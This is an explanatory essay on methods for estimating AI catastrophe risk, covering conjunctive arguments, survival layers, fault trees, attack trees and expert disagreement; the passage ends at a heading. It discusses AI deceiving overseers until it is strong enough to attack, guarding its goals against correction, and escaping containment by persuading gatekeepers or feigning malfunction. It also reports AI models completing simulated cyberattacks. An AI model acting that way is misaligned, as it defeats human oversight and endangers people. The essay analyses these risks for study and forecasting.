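Carlsmith also argues that some claims really are conjunctive. One example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone estimating its probability *should* break it into parts and multiply. Other claims only look conjunctive because someone has divided them badly. Carlsmith thinks the skill is to find how many separate conditions an argument actually has, and to make any common cause its own premise. If Trump's chances in 2015 depended on whether he was an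 unusually effective campaigner, forecasters needed to estimate the probability that he was, and allow for some chance that he would win even if he wasn't.

He had trouble finding a similar factor for AI. The difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection to how soon AGI arrives, so one fact about the world is unlikely to settle both. But someone's beliefs about the two can still be linked, because if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about one, that would be a reason to trust him about the other. Carlsmith even suggested a two-step argument that estimates the chance of AGI by 2070, and then the chance that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what follows. Almost the whole dispute is about the second step.

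Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thinks survival is conjunctive. He expects little time between the first sufficiently capable AGI and the first disastrous deployment, and he expects people to waste any warning they get. He cites the coronavirus pandemic, which cost around $10 trillion and which he predicted would not even stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he expects developers to spend years working with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem, and he points to the strong public reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. On Carlsmith's view, people will have many chances to prevent a catastrophe and need only some of them to work, whereas on Soares's view they will have a few chances in quick succession and need all of them to work.

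### Avoiding a loss or reaching a win

Eli Lifland, the forecaster whose answers to Carlsmith's questions multiplied to 30%, had a related complaint. He thinks asking how humanity might avoid a catastrophe leads people to underestimate the danger. Good players of strategy board games look for "win conditions", positions from which they would be confident of winning. For AI, a win condition would be a situation in which catastrophe was very unlikely and would stay that way. For example, the major developers might agree to slow down, use limited AI systems to detect dangerous ones, and do a great deal of alignment research in the meantime.

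In principle, both ways of asking should give the same answer. But Lifland suspects that people who think about avoiding catastrophe picture one AI system, or a small set of them, and ask whether it would take over. Safety requires that *no* developer deploys a system that does. If there are 20 developers, each with an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A forecaster with one company in mind might say 5% and feel quite pessimistic. (The developers would not really be independent. If they all used the same methods and succeeded or failed together, 5% would be correct.)

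Carlsmith replied that the probability of a good future is too broad a target, because it also depends on whether people misuse well-behaved AI, whether the future is merely mediocre, and whether something unrelated to AI goes wrong. He accepted that it is important to reach a state where nobody deploys a system that would disempower humanity, and that his report could have emphasized this more. At a minimum, Lifland wanted forecasters to make both kinds of estimate and reconcile them, and nothing in Carlsmith's reply counts against that.

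### Four layers of safety

A model by three philosophers starts from survival and still gives the long list to catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways for humanity to survive:

- *Technical plateau:* scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
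- *Oversight:* people reliably detect and disable any AI that does have the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, a common picture in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only if something passes through a hole in every slice. The probability of destruction is therefore

P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | the first fails) × P(alignment fails | both fail) × P(oversight fails | all three fail)

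The period they consider is a few thousand years, much longer than Carlsmith's. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not a world where AI governs and otherwise leaves people a good deal of freedom. These are some of the imaginary forecasters they describe, with the probability that each layer works if the earlier ones have failed:

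| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ only by a factor of nine. Another imaginary forecaster gives every layer somewhere between 5% and 25%. The risk is then between 32% and 81%. (The paper has 24% as the lower figure, which is what five layers would give.)

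Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so, because every layer faces a serious obstacle. Heavy investment and rapid progress make a technical plateau doubtful. A ban would need the agreement of countries and companies that each want the benefits of better AI. Powerful AI systems might compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to be almost perfect for a very long time. Even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that a technical plateau or a ban will succeed must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of working if both fail, to keep the risk from exceeding 5%.

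Any one of the four layers on their list is enough for survival, so destruction requires all four to fail. The moderate optimist's 6% is Soares's 1 in 2ⁿ with n equal to 4. With three layers it would have been 12.5%, and with five, 3%. Because the figure depends so heavily on the number of layers, it is a poor estimate of the risk. It works better as a challenge to optimists, because the structure of the model already favours them. Anyone who accepts these four layers and argues for a risk far below 6% has to defend a chance of success well above 50% for at least some of them.

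### Layers that fail together, and layers nobody listed

Each probability in the formula supposes that the earlier layers have failed, but it is easy to forget this when choosing the numbers. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, gives an example. People may well use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the AI doing the overseeing is itself aligned. Suppose oversight has a 50% chance in general, and half of that comes from methods that need aligned AI. If alignment has already failed, those methods are gone and oversight has only a 25% chance. The total risk is then

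0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

This is one and a half times the original 6.25%. Grossi then supposes that a third of oversight's 50% chance of success comes from methods that need aligned AI and another third from a successful ban on research, which leaves oversight with less than 17% and raises the total to 10.4%. Both results rely on dividing probability equally among possibilities one knows nothing about, a rule he admits is controversial. They show that someone who says 50% for every layer out of modesty probably hasn't asked how likely the fourth layer is to work once the other three have failed. They don't reveal an error in the original calculation, which defined the 50% as conditional on the earlier layers failing.

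An attempt at one layer can also damage another. Grossi imagines that an accident frightens governments into cutting off research funding, but somebody builds a powerful AI anyway, largely by letting AI systems improve themselves. Human researchers would have fallen behind, so oversight would be less likely to work than if nobody had tried for a ban. An estimate of the chance that oversight works should therefore assume that a ban was attempted and failed.

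Leaving out layers, by contrast, makes the risk estimate too high. Cappelen and colleagues mention some odd ways humanity might survive, including sheer luck, a merger of humans with AI, and a lasting stalemate between hostile AI systems, and they suggest adding a layer for "other survival stories". Grossi objects that nobody knows what probability to give this layer. Giving it 50% halves the risk to 3.1%, but if it contains four separate stories at 50% each, the risk falls to 0.39%. He concludes that no particular number or range for the total risk is justified.

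That conclusion is too strong. The fall from 3.1% to 0.39% comes from giving every named story a 50% chance. Someone who gave the unknown stories a combined 50% chance, then split them into four equally likely ones, should give each about 16%, since 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5. The total would stay at 3.1%. Learning about a promising new route to survival would justify lowering the risk estimate, but relabelling an old one would not. Grossi is right that the catch-all number is a guess, but leaving out a way to survive does make the estimated risk too high.

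Critics also dispute the case against the individual layers. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that conflict between powerful AI and people need not end in destruction. Nation-states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict with people, but this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Svarc also finds the evidence about present methods thin. In one cited example of a system learning the wrong goal, a language model asked the user an unnecessary question before doing some simple algebra. If Svarc's objections persuaded the moderate optimist to raise the chance that alignment succeeds from 50% to 90%, the total risk would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%, a bigger change than either of Grossi's corrections for overlap.

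### The same mistake in reverse

Pessimists can exploit long lists as well. Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a true probability of 1%. The combined risk is about 10%. If people avoid extreme probabilities and say 5% for each, it rises to about 40%. Pessimists seldom write this calculation out. More often they say that the case for doom is disjunctive and let the listener imagine the combined risk, which makes the inflated estimates harder to spot.

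A list of requirements for survival has the same effect. In a dialogue posted on the forum LessWrong, a character called Simplicia raises this with the pessimist Doomimir, who has been arguing that an AI may behave well while it is weaker than people and they can still correct it, then turn on them once it is stronger. Doomimir expects perhaps two dozen things to change between those periods. Engineers might foresee three-quarters of them, but some of their solutions would fail on the first real attempt, and nobody would have prepared for the rest.

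Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the correct probability of success is 90%. Someone who wants success to look unlikely divides it into 24 requirements, gets the listener to assign 95% to each, and multiplies them as if they were independent, which gives 0.95²⁴, or 29%. To reach 90%, the listener would have had to assign each requirement about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. If the 24 requirements were always met or missed together, 95% for each would mean 95% for all of them.

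Simplicia's example is AI that makes pictures. One general training method taught it what hands and birds look like, which colours go together and much else. Before such AI existed, a sceptic could have counted these as separate problems and said that nobody could solve so many at once. A reader of the dialogue objected that early image generators were terrible, and that developers improved them over many attempts because a bad picture does no harm. The example supports Simplicia on whether the 24 requirements are separate, but it doesn't address Doomimir's other claim, that there will be only one try. Doomimir calls the question stupid and never answers it.

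Soares answered the same charge when he later published a much longer list of things that must go right, from the state of the world to the internal politics of the company that first builds AGI. He agreed that the items are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than their product, and he named competence as the common cause. If humanity became much better at handling AGI than it has been at handling other problems, many of the items would go right together. Adding items to the list therefore can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He still puts the risk of ruin above 90%, but a critic can now dispute his view of that competence instead of a long list of items.

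### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

A recent dispute shows how hard it is to apply the charge fairly. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He named five things that might prevent this and gave each a probability on the supposition that the others hadn't worked:

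| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The Bulldog considers 2.6% a shockingly high risk to take with everyone's life, but far too low to support the book's title. He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, arguing that his probabilities were conditional and that each step of the case for doom is controversial. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the Bulldog had committed all three errors Yudkowsky describes.

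Harms's best evidence concerns the third row. The Bulldog expects better alignment methods to succeed partly because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can shape an AI's drives. But the third row applies only if ordinary training, which already includes reinforcement learning, has failed. The Bulldog therefore counted some of the same reasons for hope twice. Lowering the chance that better methods succeed from 70% to 40% would double the final risk to 5.2%.

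The fourth row is less clear. Harms says that for a near miss to save humanity, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology almost permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33% instead of 60%. Harms takes this from the Bulldog's own illustration of how 80% chances multiply, but a multiple-stage fallacy starts the same way. An AI that had just killed thousands of people would make noticing and banding together almost certain, and a ban might only need to last until researchers had solved alignment. Accepting Harms's 33% would raise the final risk from 2.6% to 4.4%, or to 8.7% with the change to the third row as well.

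Harms also lists routes that the five rows leave out, such as people using AI to build a weapon, or humans gradually losing influence without any attack. The Bulldog had separately estimated about an 8% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, so his estimate for all AI catastrophes is closer to 10%.

Finally, Harms recommends using only two stages: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and if they do build it, things might be fine. This can't change the answer by itself, because combining the two rows about alignment gives a 91% chance of success and the product is still 2.6%. On the Bulldog's numbers, the risk if people build superintelligence and don't shut it down is about 3%, while Harms thinks that anyone who puts it below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. Using two stages might help if seeing the 91% made the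 Bulldog realize he didn't believe it. Without the two alignment rows, his overall risk would be 29% instead of 2.6%.

A commenter on Harms's post, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, appealed to De Morgan's law, the rule of logic that if an outcome needs both A and B, the failure of either one prevents it. The commenter inferred that since doom requires many things, survival requires only one of them to fail. This is correct for the Bulldog's table, where any row is enough to save humanity. But a row can itself need several things to go right, so the inference doesn't refute Harms, whose five conditions would all have to hold for the fourth row to work.

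Harms had criticized the idea that RLHF, a way of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, would be enough. Another commenter thought the Bulldog had used the term loosely to mean current alignment methods in general. Harms agreed that he had missed this and that his argument was too narrow. Some of his criticism of the 70% in the second row therefore addressed a different claim from the Bulldog's.

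### Choosing a breakdown

The post *AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out that any event can be written as a long conjunction or a long disjunction, so arguing about which kind of event doom is has little use. Harms gives an example of a breakdown that is logically valid but useless in practice. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive it in each year. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 might put the chance of surviving that year at about 99%. But 99% for every year implies a 63% chance of catastrophe within the century, and 99.9% implies less than 10%. Hardly anybody has evidence that could distinguish 99% from 99.9% for a particular year, so the breakdown requires judgements that people can't make.

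Soares's three conditions for survival fail the test for necessity as stated, because a hard technical problem might be solved with sixty years of work. When any one safeguard on a list is supposed to be enough, each has to be checked for whether it would be. For example, a ban on AI research that collapsed after fifty years would not protect anyone for the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind.

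A common cause that makes the conditions hold or fail together raises the estimated risk in Carlsmith's model, which lists conditions for catastrophe, and lowers it in Soares's, which lists conditions for survival. Correlation between the steps is therefore an argument for pessimism only against estimates that list conditions for catastrophe. It is usually better to estimate the common cause separately, as Soares did with competence. Software can show how much such a belief affects the result. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents a tree of routes to catastrophe in which users enter their own probabilities and see how much the result changes when they change an assumption.

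Someone who has listed conditions for both catastrophe and survival can also check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and also finds 50%, 75% and 60% reasonable for Soares's three conditions for survival. Multiplying those three gives a 22.5% chance of survival, which leaves 72.5% unaccounted for. To keep the 5%, the reader has to believe that humanity would survive about 94% of the time even when at least one of Soares's conditions was missing. If that isn't believable, the reader should raise the 5%, and if it is, the reader should stop calling them conditions for survival.

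The check is useful only if the two estimates are made separately. Carlsmith's positively framed premises give 95% for survival, which exactly matches his 5% for catastrophe, because they are the same premises negated. Soares's list can lead to a different estimate from Carlsmith's because it covers different factors, such as how many years people will have to prepare and how competent the researchers will be.

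## Fault trees and attack trees

Carlsmith's six premises must all be true for a catastrophe to happen, while any one of the four layers in Cappelen and colleagues' model is enough for survival. Many threats mix the two patterns, as in the power grid example, which included both an attack and an accident. Engineers draw such mixtures as fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes.

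Fault trees come from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Jackson and colleagues describe the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The analyst writes the failure at the top, such as damage to a reactor's core, and lists what could directly cause it. The analyst then does the same for each cause, until the events are simple enough to assign probabilities to.

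### Gates and cut sets

A gate joins each event to the causes beneath it. Under an AND gate all the causes must occur, and under an OR gate any one will do. Here is a small tree in which the failure T requires A, together with either B or both C and D:

```
T: AND
├─ A (50%)
└─ OR
   ├─ B (10%)
   └─ AND
      ├─ C (40%)
      └─ D (50%)
```

The probabilities pass upward from the bottom. If the events are independent:

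- C and D: 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%
- B, or C and D: 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%
- T: 0.5 × 0.28 = 14%

If the events aren't independent, the analyst needs conditional probabilities at each gate, just as in the chain rule.

A cut set is a group of basic events that is enough to cause T, the failure at the top of the tree. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. The tree has two minimal cut sets, {A, B} and {A, C, D}. The set {A, B, C} would also cause T, but it isn't minimal because A and B are enough without C. Cut sets are useful even without numbers. For example, A appears in both minimal cut sets, so preventing A prevents T. If a cut set contains only one event, that event is a single point of failure.

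Written as a fault tree, Carlsmith's argument has one minimal cut set of six events, and the four-layer model has one of four. But if survival requires all three things on Soares's list, catastrophe has three minimal cut sets of one event each: too little time, a problem that is too hard, or an incompetent research culture. Soares and Carlsmith therefore disagree about how many single points of failure there are.

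Adding the probabilities of the cut sets also gives a quick estimate of the total. {A, B} has a probability of 5% and {A, C, D} has 10%, which add up to 15%. The correct figure is 14%, because both cut sets occur in 1% of cases and the sum counts those cases twice. A large tree can have thousands of cut sets, so software often ignores the overlaps. This causes little error when each cut set has a probability of one in a thousand, although *Can We Trust PSA?*, a study of the nuclear industry's probabilistic safety assessments, found that the cut-set technique gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. Threat models for AI use much larger probabilities, so the error can be much larger. Two independent cut sets at 60% each would add up to 120%, but the correct figure is 84%.

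### When somebody chooses the branch

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) adapted the fault tree for computer security, where an attacker, unlike a faulty valve, chooses how to cause the failure. It puts the attacker's goal at the top of the tree. In its example, the goal is to open a safe, and a thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires both listening to a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination during it.

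Each step can have a cost as well as a probability. The cost of an AND node is the sum of the costs beneath it, and the cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest branch, since the thief will take that one. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the safe's owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief will hire thugs to threaten the person instead. The pay rise makes the robbery unprofitable if the safe holds $50,000, but if it holds $100,000 the thief can still profit by using threats.

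The tree with A, B, C and D shows the same effect with probabilities. Let each figure now be the chance that a step succeeds if an attacker tries it, and suppose the attacker has the resources for only one route. C and D together succeed 20% of the time and B only 10%, so the attacker goes for C and D, and the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Here is what three defences would achieve against random failures and against this attacker:

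| Defence | Probability of T from random failures | Attacker's chance of reaching T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 10% |
| Make B impossible | 10% | 10% |
| Reduce C from 40% to 10% | 7.3% | 5% |
| Reduce A from 50% to 25% | 7% | 5% |

Making B impossible reduces the risk from random failures but doesn't affect the attacker, who wasn't going to use B. Reducing C to a quarter of its old value only halves the attacker's chance of success, from 10% to 5%, because the attacker switches to B. Without that switch, the chance would fall to 2.5%. Any reduction in A reduces the attacker's chance by the same proportion, because the attacker can't avoid A.

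Schneier's larger example was PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. An attacker could record the victim's typing or tamper with the program far more easily than break the encryption. People worried about the length of the encryption keys, but making them longer only added difficulty to a branch of the tree that no sensible attacker would choose. He also stressed that which attacks in a tree are plausible depends on the attacker. Organized criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, whereas bored graduate students testing a system usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail.

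Analysts who use an attack tree assume that attackers know which branch is best. Some attackers don't, and a defender may catch them trying a worse one. But assuming that they know is usually safer when the adversary has time to explore the options.

### A tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied fault trees to AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They call their model ASI-PATH. It covers one kind of story, in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself repeatedly until it becomes a superintelligence. At the top of the tree, an AND gate joins two events: the superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and it acts in ways that cause a global catastrophe. Each of these has three conditions beneath it, and all six are necessary:

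1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Somebody creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

These conditions form a list like Carlsmith's, but Barrett and Baum divide the creation of a seed AI, the failure of containment and the failure to give the AI safe goals into lower levels with several alternatives. A seed AI, for example, could have a new design or could copy a human brain. Copying a brain requires scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model. For a new design, Barrett and Baum list four possible routes, one labelled "other". They also attach possible interventions, such as review boards for risky research, to the events that these might influence. Review boards might be more effective against projects that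 need a large dedicated laboratory than against an AI that emerges from existing networks.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought estimating them properly would take much more research. They were also unsure which gates to draw in places. For example, four kinds of safety measure might go into the seed AI before it starts improving itself: safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to correction, and anything else. Perhaps one is enough, since people can fix the AI's goals later if it stays open to correction. Or perhaps all four are needed, since safe goals are no use if they don't last. Barrett and Baum labelled this gate "AND/OR?".

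The choice of gate can matter far more than the probabilities assigned to the measures. Suppose each of the four measures has an independent 50% chance of failing. If any one of them is enough for safety, the probability of overall failure is 6%, because all four must fail. If all four are needed, it is 94%. Lowering each measure's chance of failing to 40% changes these figures only to 3% and 87%. An analyst unsure about the gate should therefore work on that question before refining the 50% estimate. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the tree.

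Gates are also easy to get wrong in ordinary prose. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the containment of the finished superintelligence fails. In the next sentence they say that the AI gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. If each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 75% with "or" but 25% with "and". Their definitions support "and", since an AI that never becomes superintelligent can't use a superintelligence's powers to escape.

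ASI-PATH is formally a fault tree, but parts of it would work better as an attack tree. A coding error that spoils an AI's goals is an accidental failure, like a faulty valve, but a superintelligence that wants to escape containment could choose among several routes, like Schneier's thief. Barrett and Baum mention that it might talk its human gatekeepers into releasing it, pretend to malfunction, or affect the outside world in a way its designers hadn't thought of. Training the gatekeepers to resist persuasion would therefore reduce the risk by less than one would calculate from the tree, because the AI could try another route.

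### Where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used the top of the tree to study a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom had argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a superintelligent AI could well be catastrophic, and Goertzel had published two long replies. Baum and colleagues traced the dispute to three of the six conditions.

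On containment, Bostrom, like Doomimir in the LessWrong dialogue, worries that an AI with bad values will behave well until it is strong enough to attack, which he calls the "treacherous turn". Goertzel thinks that sustained deception is hard, so an AI would show its bad values before it had learned to hide them. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". On safe goals, Bostrom argues that human values are much harder to build in than a simple aim such as calculating the digits of pi. Goertzel agrees that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but doubts that they are extraordinarily hard for a system that can learn other complicated things.

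Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about what happens if people fail to give the AI good values. Bostrom expects it to protect whatever goals it has, because a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve its current ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same few values, such as joy, growth and choice. He admits that some versions of those values could be abhorrent to people.

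Baum and colleagues translated these positions into probabilities. The numbers are theirs, and neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied them:

| Condition | Following Bostrom | Following Goertzel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 2.3 |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Product | 51% | 10% | 5.1 |

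Of the three disputes, the one over the treacherous turn contributes least to the gap. Baum and colleagues reasoned that spotting an AI's bad values early is just one part of containing it, so they allowed a difference of only ten percentage points.

They then weighed the arguments themselves, giving Goertzel's view 90% of the weight on containment and 70% on safe goals, and Bostrom's view 90% on whether an AI would keep its goals. The resulting risk was 25%. They favoured the sordid stumble partly because the AI of 2017 came nowhere near outwitting people with lies, a reason that is weaker now. But even with all the weight on Bostrom's view of containment, the risk would rise only to 30%.

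These totals are not forecasts. Baum and colleagues set the other three conditions to 100% for convenience, although they thought the creation of a seed AI was far from certain. They also warn that their estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The ratio in the last row doesn't depend on those three conditions, as long as Bostrom and Goertzel agree about them. If there were only a 10% chance that anyone would build a seed AI, the two totals would be 5.1% and 1%, which still differ by a factor of about five.

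The tree also helps explain a practical disagreement about whether to isolate AI development. Bostrom had proposed a single international project whose scientists would be cut off from the rest of the world, while Goertzel thought an open project would be safer because the AI would learn from many people. Strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may make it harder for the AI to learn human values. Baum and colleagues left the size of this trade-off open, but their numbers can be used to limit it. In their numbers for Bostrom's view, the chance of failing to give the AI safe goals is 90% and can rise only to 100%, so confinement is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of containment failing from 60% to anything below 54%. In those for Goertzel's view, the chance of failing to give the AI safe goals is 40% and could also rise to 100%. In that worst case, confinement would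 be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of containment failing from 50% to below 20%. Anyone trying to settle the argument about confinement should therefore find out how hard it is to teach an AI human values.

Later modelers have used diagrams for the same purpose. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* is part of a project whose model has a node for each of the main disputed hypotheses.

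### Branches left off the tree

ASI-PATH has many boxes labelled "other", and whoever fills in the numbers has to decide how much probability to put there. People are bad at this. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of their 1978 article, describe experiments with a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. One group saw this version and estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Another saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. If the people in the second group had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its whole share to "all other problems". These are the average answers from one of the experiments:

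| Branch | Full tree | Pruned tree | Pruned tree, if people had adjusted fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 26% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 19% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed | – |
| Vandalism or mischief | 5% | removed | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 47% |

"All other problems" should have risen by 39 percentage points, but it rose by only 6. Most of the probability from the removed branches went to the named branches people could still see. When the experimenters removed the other three named branches instead, people gave "all other problems" 23%, when it should have been 61%.

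Experienced garage mechanics did better, but still underestimated what the pruned tree left out. They gave "all other problems" 6% on the full tree and 22% on the pruned one, where it should have been 44%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about the subject were also less biased, but still adjusted too little. For unprecedented threats, there may be nobody with experience comparable to a mechanic's.

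Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. Amos Tversky, one of the psychologists behind the Linda experiment, and Derek Koehler explained both results in 1994 with what they called support theory. In this theory people judge descriptions of events, and each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

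P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. Naming the parts of a description tends to increase its total support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. "All other problems" has little support compared with the problems it includes, so people underestimate it.

The numbers from the car experiment fit this well. If we treat the full tree's percentages as measures of support, the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems have a combined support of 53. For "all other problems" to get 14% on the pruned tree, its support must be about 9, since 9 / (9 + 53) is roughly 14%. That is up from 8 on the full tree. The removed branches had a combined support of 39 on the full tree, and almost none of that support moved to "all other problems" on the pruned one.

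Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three other possible explanations: that people can't think of the missing causes, that they are unsure which causes belong in which branch, and that they find the tree credible as it stands. The last needn't be a mistake, since a driver may reasonably assume that a diagram that looks like an expert's work includes the main causes. But this is a poor assumption about a tree of AI risks, because the experts admit that they don't know all the causes.

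An obvious remedy is to name some examples of what "other" could include before giving it a probability, but this can push the estimate too high. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the share of US deaths due to various causes. On average, the students attributed 58% to natural causes, but the estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%, closer to the true figure of about 92%. For unnatural causes, the estimate was 32% for the whole category and 53% for its parts combined, further from the true figure of about 8%. A long list of named routes to catastrophe can therefore make the danger seem greater even when the original estimate already included every route. Forecasters can usefully estimate "other" both as one category and as several, and treat the gap as a measure of how little they know.

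In an estimate of the total probability, a route missing from the tree matters in proportion to its own probability, which the formula for incomplete lists takes into account. It can matter much more when someone is choosing a defence against an adversary, because an attacker who finds every listed route blocked will turn to the missing one. Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. He adds that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack.

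### Why long chains change suddenly

Some branches consist of many steps that must all succeed. If an attack has 32 independent steps and the attacker succeeds at each 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.9³² of the time, or about 3%. At 99% per step it succeeds 72% of the time:

| Success rate at each step | Success rate over 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
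| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Raising each step's success rate by nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, cuts its failure rate from one in ten to one in a hundred. Over 32 steps, the average number of failures falls from 3.2 to 0.32, so runs with no failures go from being rare to being the majority.

An attacker can get the same improvement without becoming more skilled. If each step has a 90% chance of success and a failed step can be tried once more, with the second attempt independent of the first, the chance of completing the step is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. One retry per step thus raises the success rate of the whole attack from 3% to 72%. It therefore matters a lot whether a mistake gives the attacker away. The 3% would also be too low if the steps shared a common cause.

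The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, these results would correspond to success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% per step. Ten attempts are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but under these assumptions, an improvement of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the completion rate.

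The change was sharper on a harder range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports on a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its two successors succeeded in every completed run, 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A forecaster who tracked only whether models completed the range would have seen no progress until one did.

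We can't tell from the success rates alone whether the newer models became slightly more reliable at many steps or overcame one obstacle that had stopped the older model. But AISI saw the newer models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not observed on its ranges before. This suggests that greater reliability wasn't the whole explanation.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with either model, but they do change the costs in an attack tree. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An analyst who had priced this branch at the cost of a team of skilled hackers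 would need to replace that figure with a few hundred dollars plus the cost of obtaining such a model without its safeguards. If that total is low enough, this branch becomes the cheapest for attackers who previously used another.

Zero Energy also shows how hard it is to list every branch. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as "threat-modelled", and Constantin reports that AISI spent five months on it with a security firm and had the National Cyber Security Centre review the design. The models still found unintended ways in. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

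### What risk modelers still can't do

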